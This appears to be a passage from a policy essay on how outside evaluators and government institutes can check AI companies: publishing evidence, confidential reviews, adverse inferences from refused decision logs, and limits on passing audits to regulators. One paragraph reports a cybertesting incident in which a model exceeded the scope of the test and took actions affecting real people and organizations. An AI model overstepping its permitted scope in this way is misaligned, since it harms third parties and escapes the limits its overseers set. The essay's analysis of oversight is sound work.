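If evaluators depend on companies, someone has to check the evaluators. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had investigated well, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Competitors could also learn from each other's safety practices, which are hard for them to discuss privately for legal and social reasons.

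Cotra also thinks AI companies' current claims about safety are too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend their time producing evidence instead of checking them. An internal audit report could be an exception, because a finding such as a committee not approving a model before staff used it is specific enough to check.

This proposal is persuasive for test results and descriptions of how a company monitors its models. It is riskier for interviews and internal critiques, because people are warier when their words may be published. If METR published what the two engineers told it about the head of research, it would probably hear less from engineers at the next company. An evaluator could publish its data and methods in full and keep what individuals said confidential, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator on the points that are hardest to check.

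Some companies might prefer a confidential review, in which an outsider checks whether they follow their own safety framework and reports only to management and the board. The outsider could be as blunt as it liked, and the board would gain a second source of information. The public would gain much less, because a company could keep a bad review quiet and choose a gentler reviewer the next year, unless it had agreed in advance to publish at least the reviewer's name and overall verdict.

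### When a company refuses

The 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to internal risk assessments and decision logs. If a company refused, auditors could draw an adverse inference, meaning they would assume the missing records counted against it. The paper also discusses reduced penalties for companies that disclose their violations.

METR now has to persuade a company to share a document, and the company may lose little by refusing. If the evaluator drew an adverse inference from a refusal, the company would get a worse verdict.

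How much a refusal to show decision logs should raise an evaluator's suspicion depends on why companies refuse. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have skipped a release gate, and 12 of them refuse to show their logs. Of the other 80, 8 refuse because of trade secrets. Then 12 of the 20 refusals come from developers that skipped a gate, so a refusal should raise the evaluator's estimate that a company skipped one from 20% to 60%. If 32 of the other 80 refused instead of 8, there would be 44 refusals, and the estimate should rise only to about 27%.

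Treating a company's refusal to share logs as evidence against it therefore works best if evaluators can accommodate honest reasons for secrecy, such as by reading the logs at the company's offices without taking copies. A company that still refuses has fewer innocent explanations.

The rule also doesn't help with records that were never made. A developer that expects evaluators to ask for its decision logs may keep shorter ones, or make awkward decisions by telephone. Evaluators could treat missing logs as a bad sign too, as long as they had said beforehand which decisions the developer should record.

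### Evaluators who work for a government

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI ran the tests itself, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's candor to learn about the incident. It also had to be candid about its own part, because it had deliberately given the model internet access.

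An evaluator that only tests models has little effect on what a company's auditors write, but it would have more if it asked for internal audit reports. A developer that gives METR a report mainly risks bad publicity, whereas a government institute might pass the report to an agency that can impose penalties. Even if an institute has no duty to share reports today, a later government could create one, and the report would still be in the institute's files.

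The difference between sharing information with an outside evaluator and sharing it with a regulator is one of degree. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents, and a court could order METR to produce documents. But a government may be able to pass a report between offices without asking a judge, and the developer might not find out.

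A legislature could respond with a use restriction like the one for nuclear plants. The institute could read internal audits but share them with enforcers only when a danger was urgent or the company had left it uncorrected. In the invented example, the institute would pass the finding about the release gate to the regulator only if the developer failed to change its access system on time. Managers would then have a reason to fix what their auditors found, and auditors would have less reason to leave problems out of their reports.
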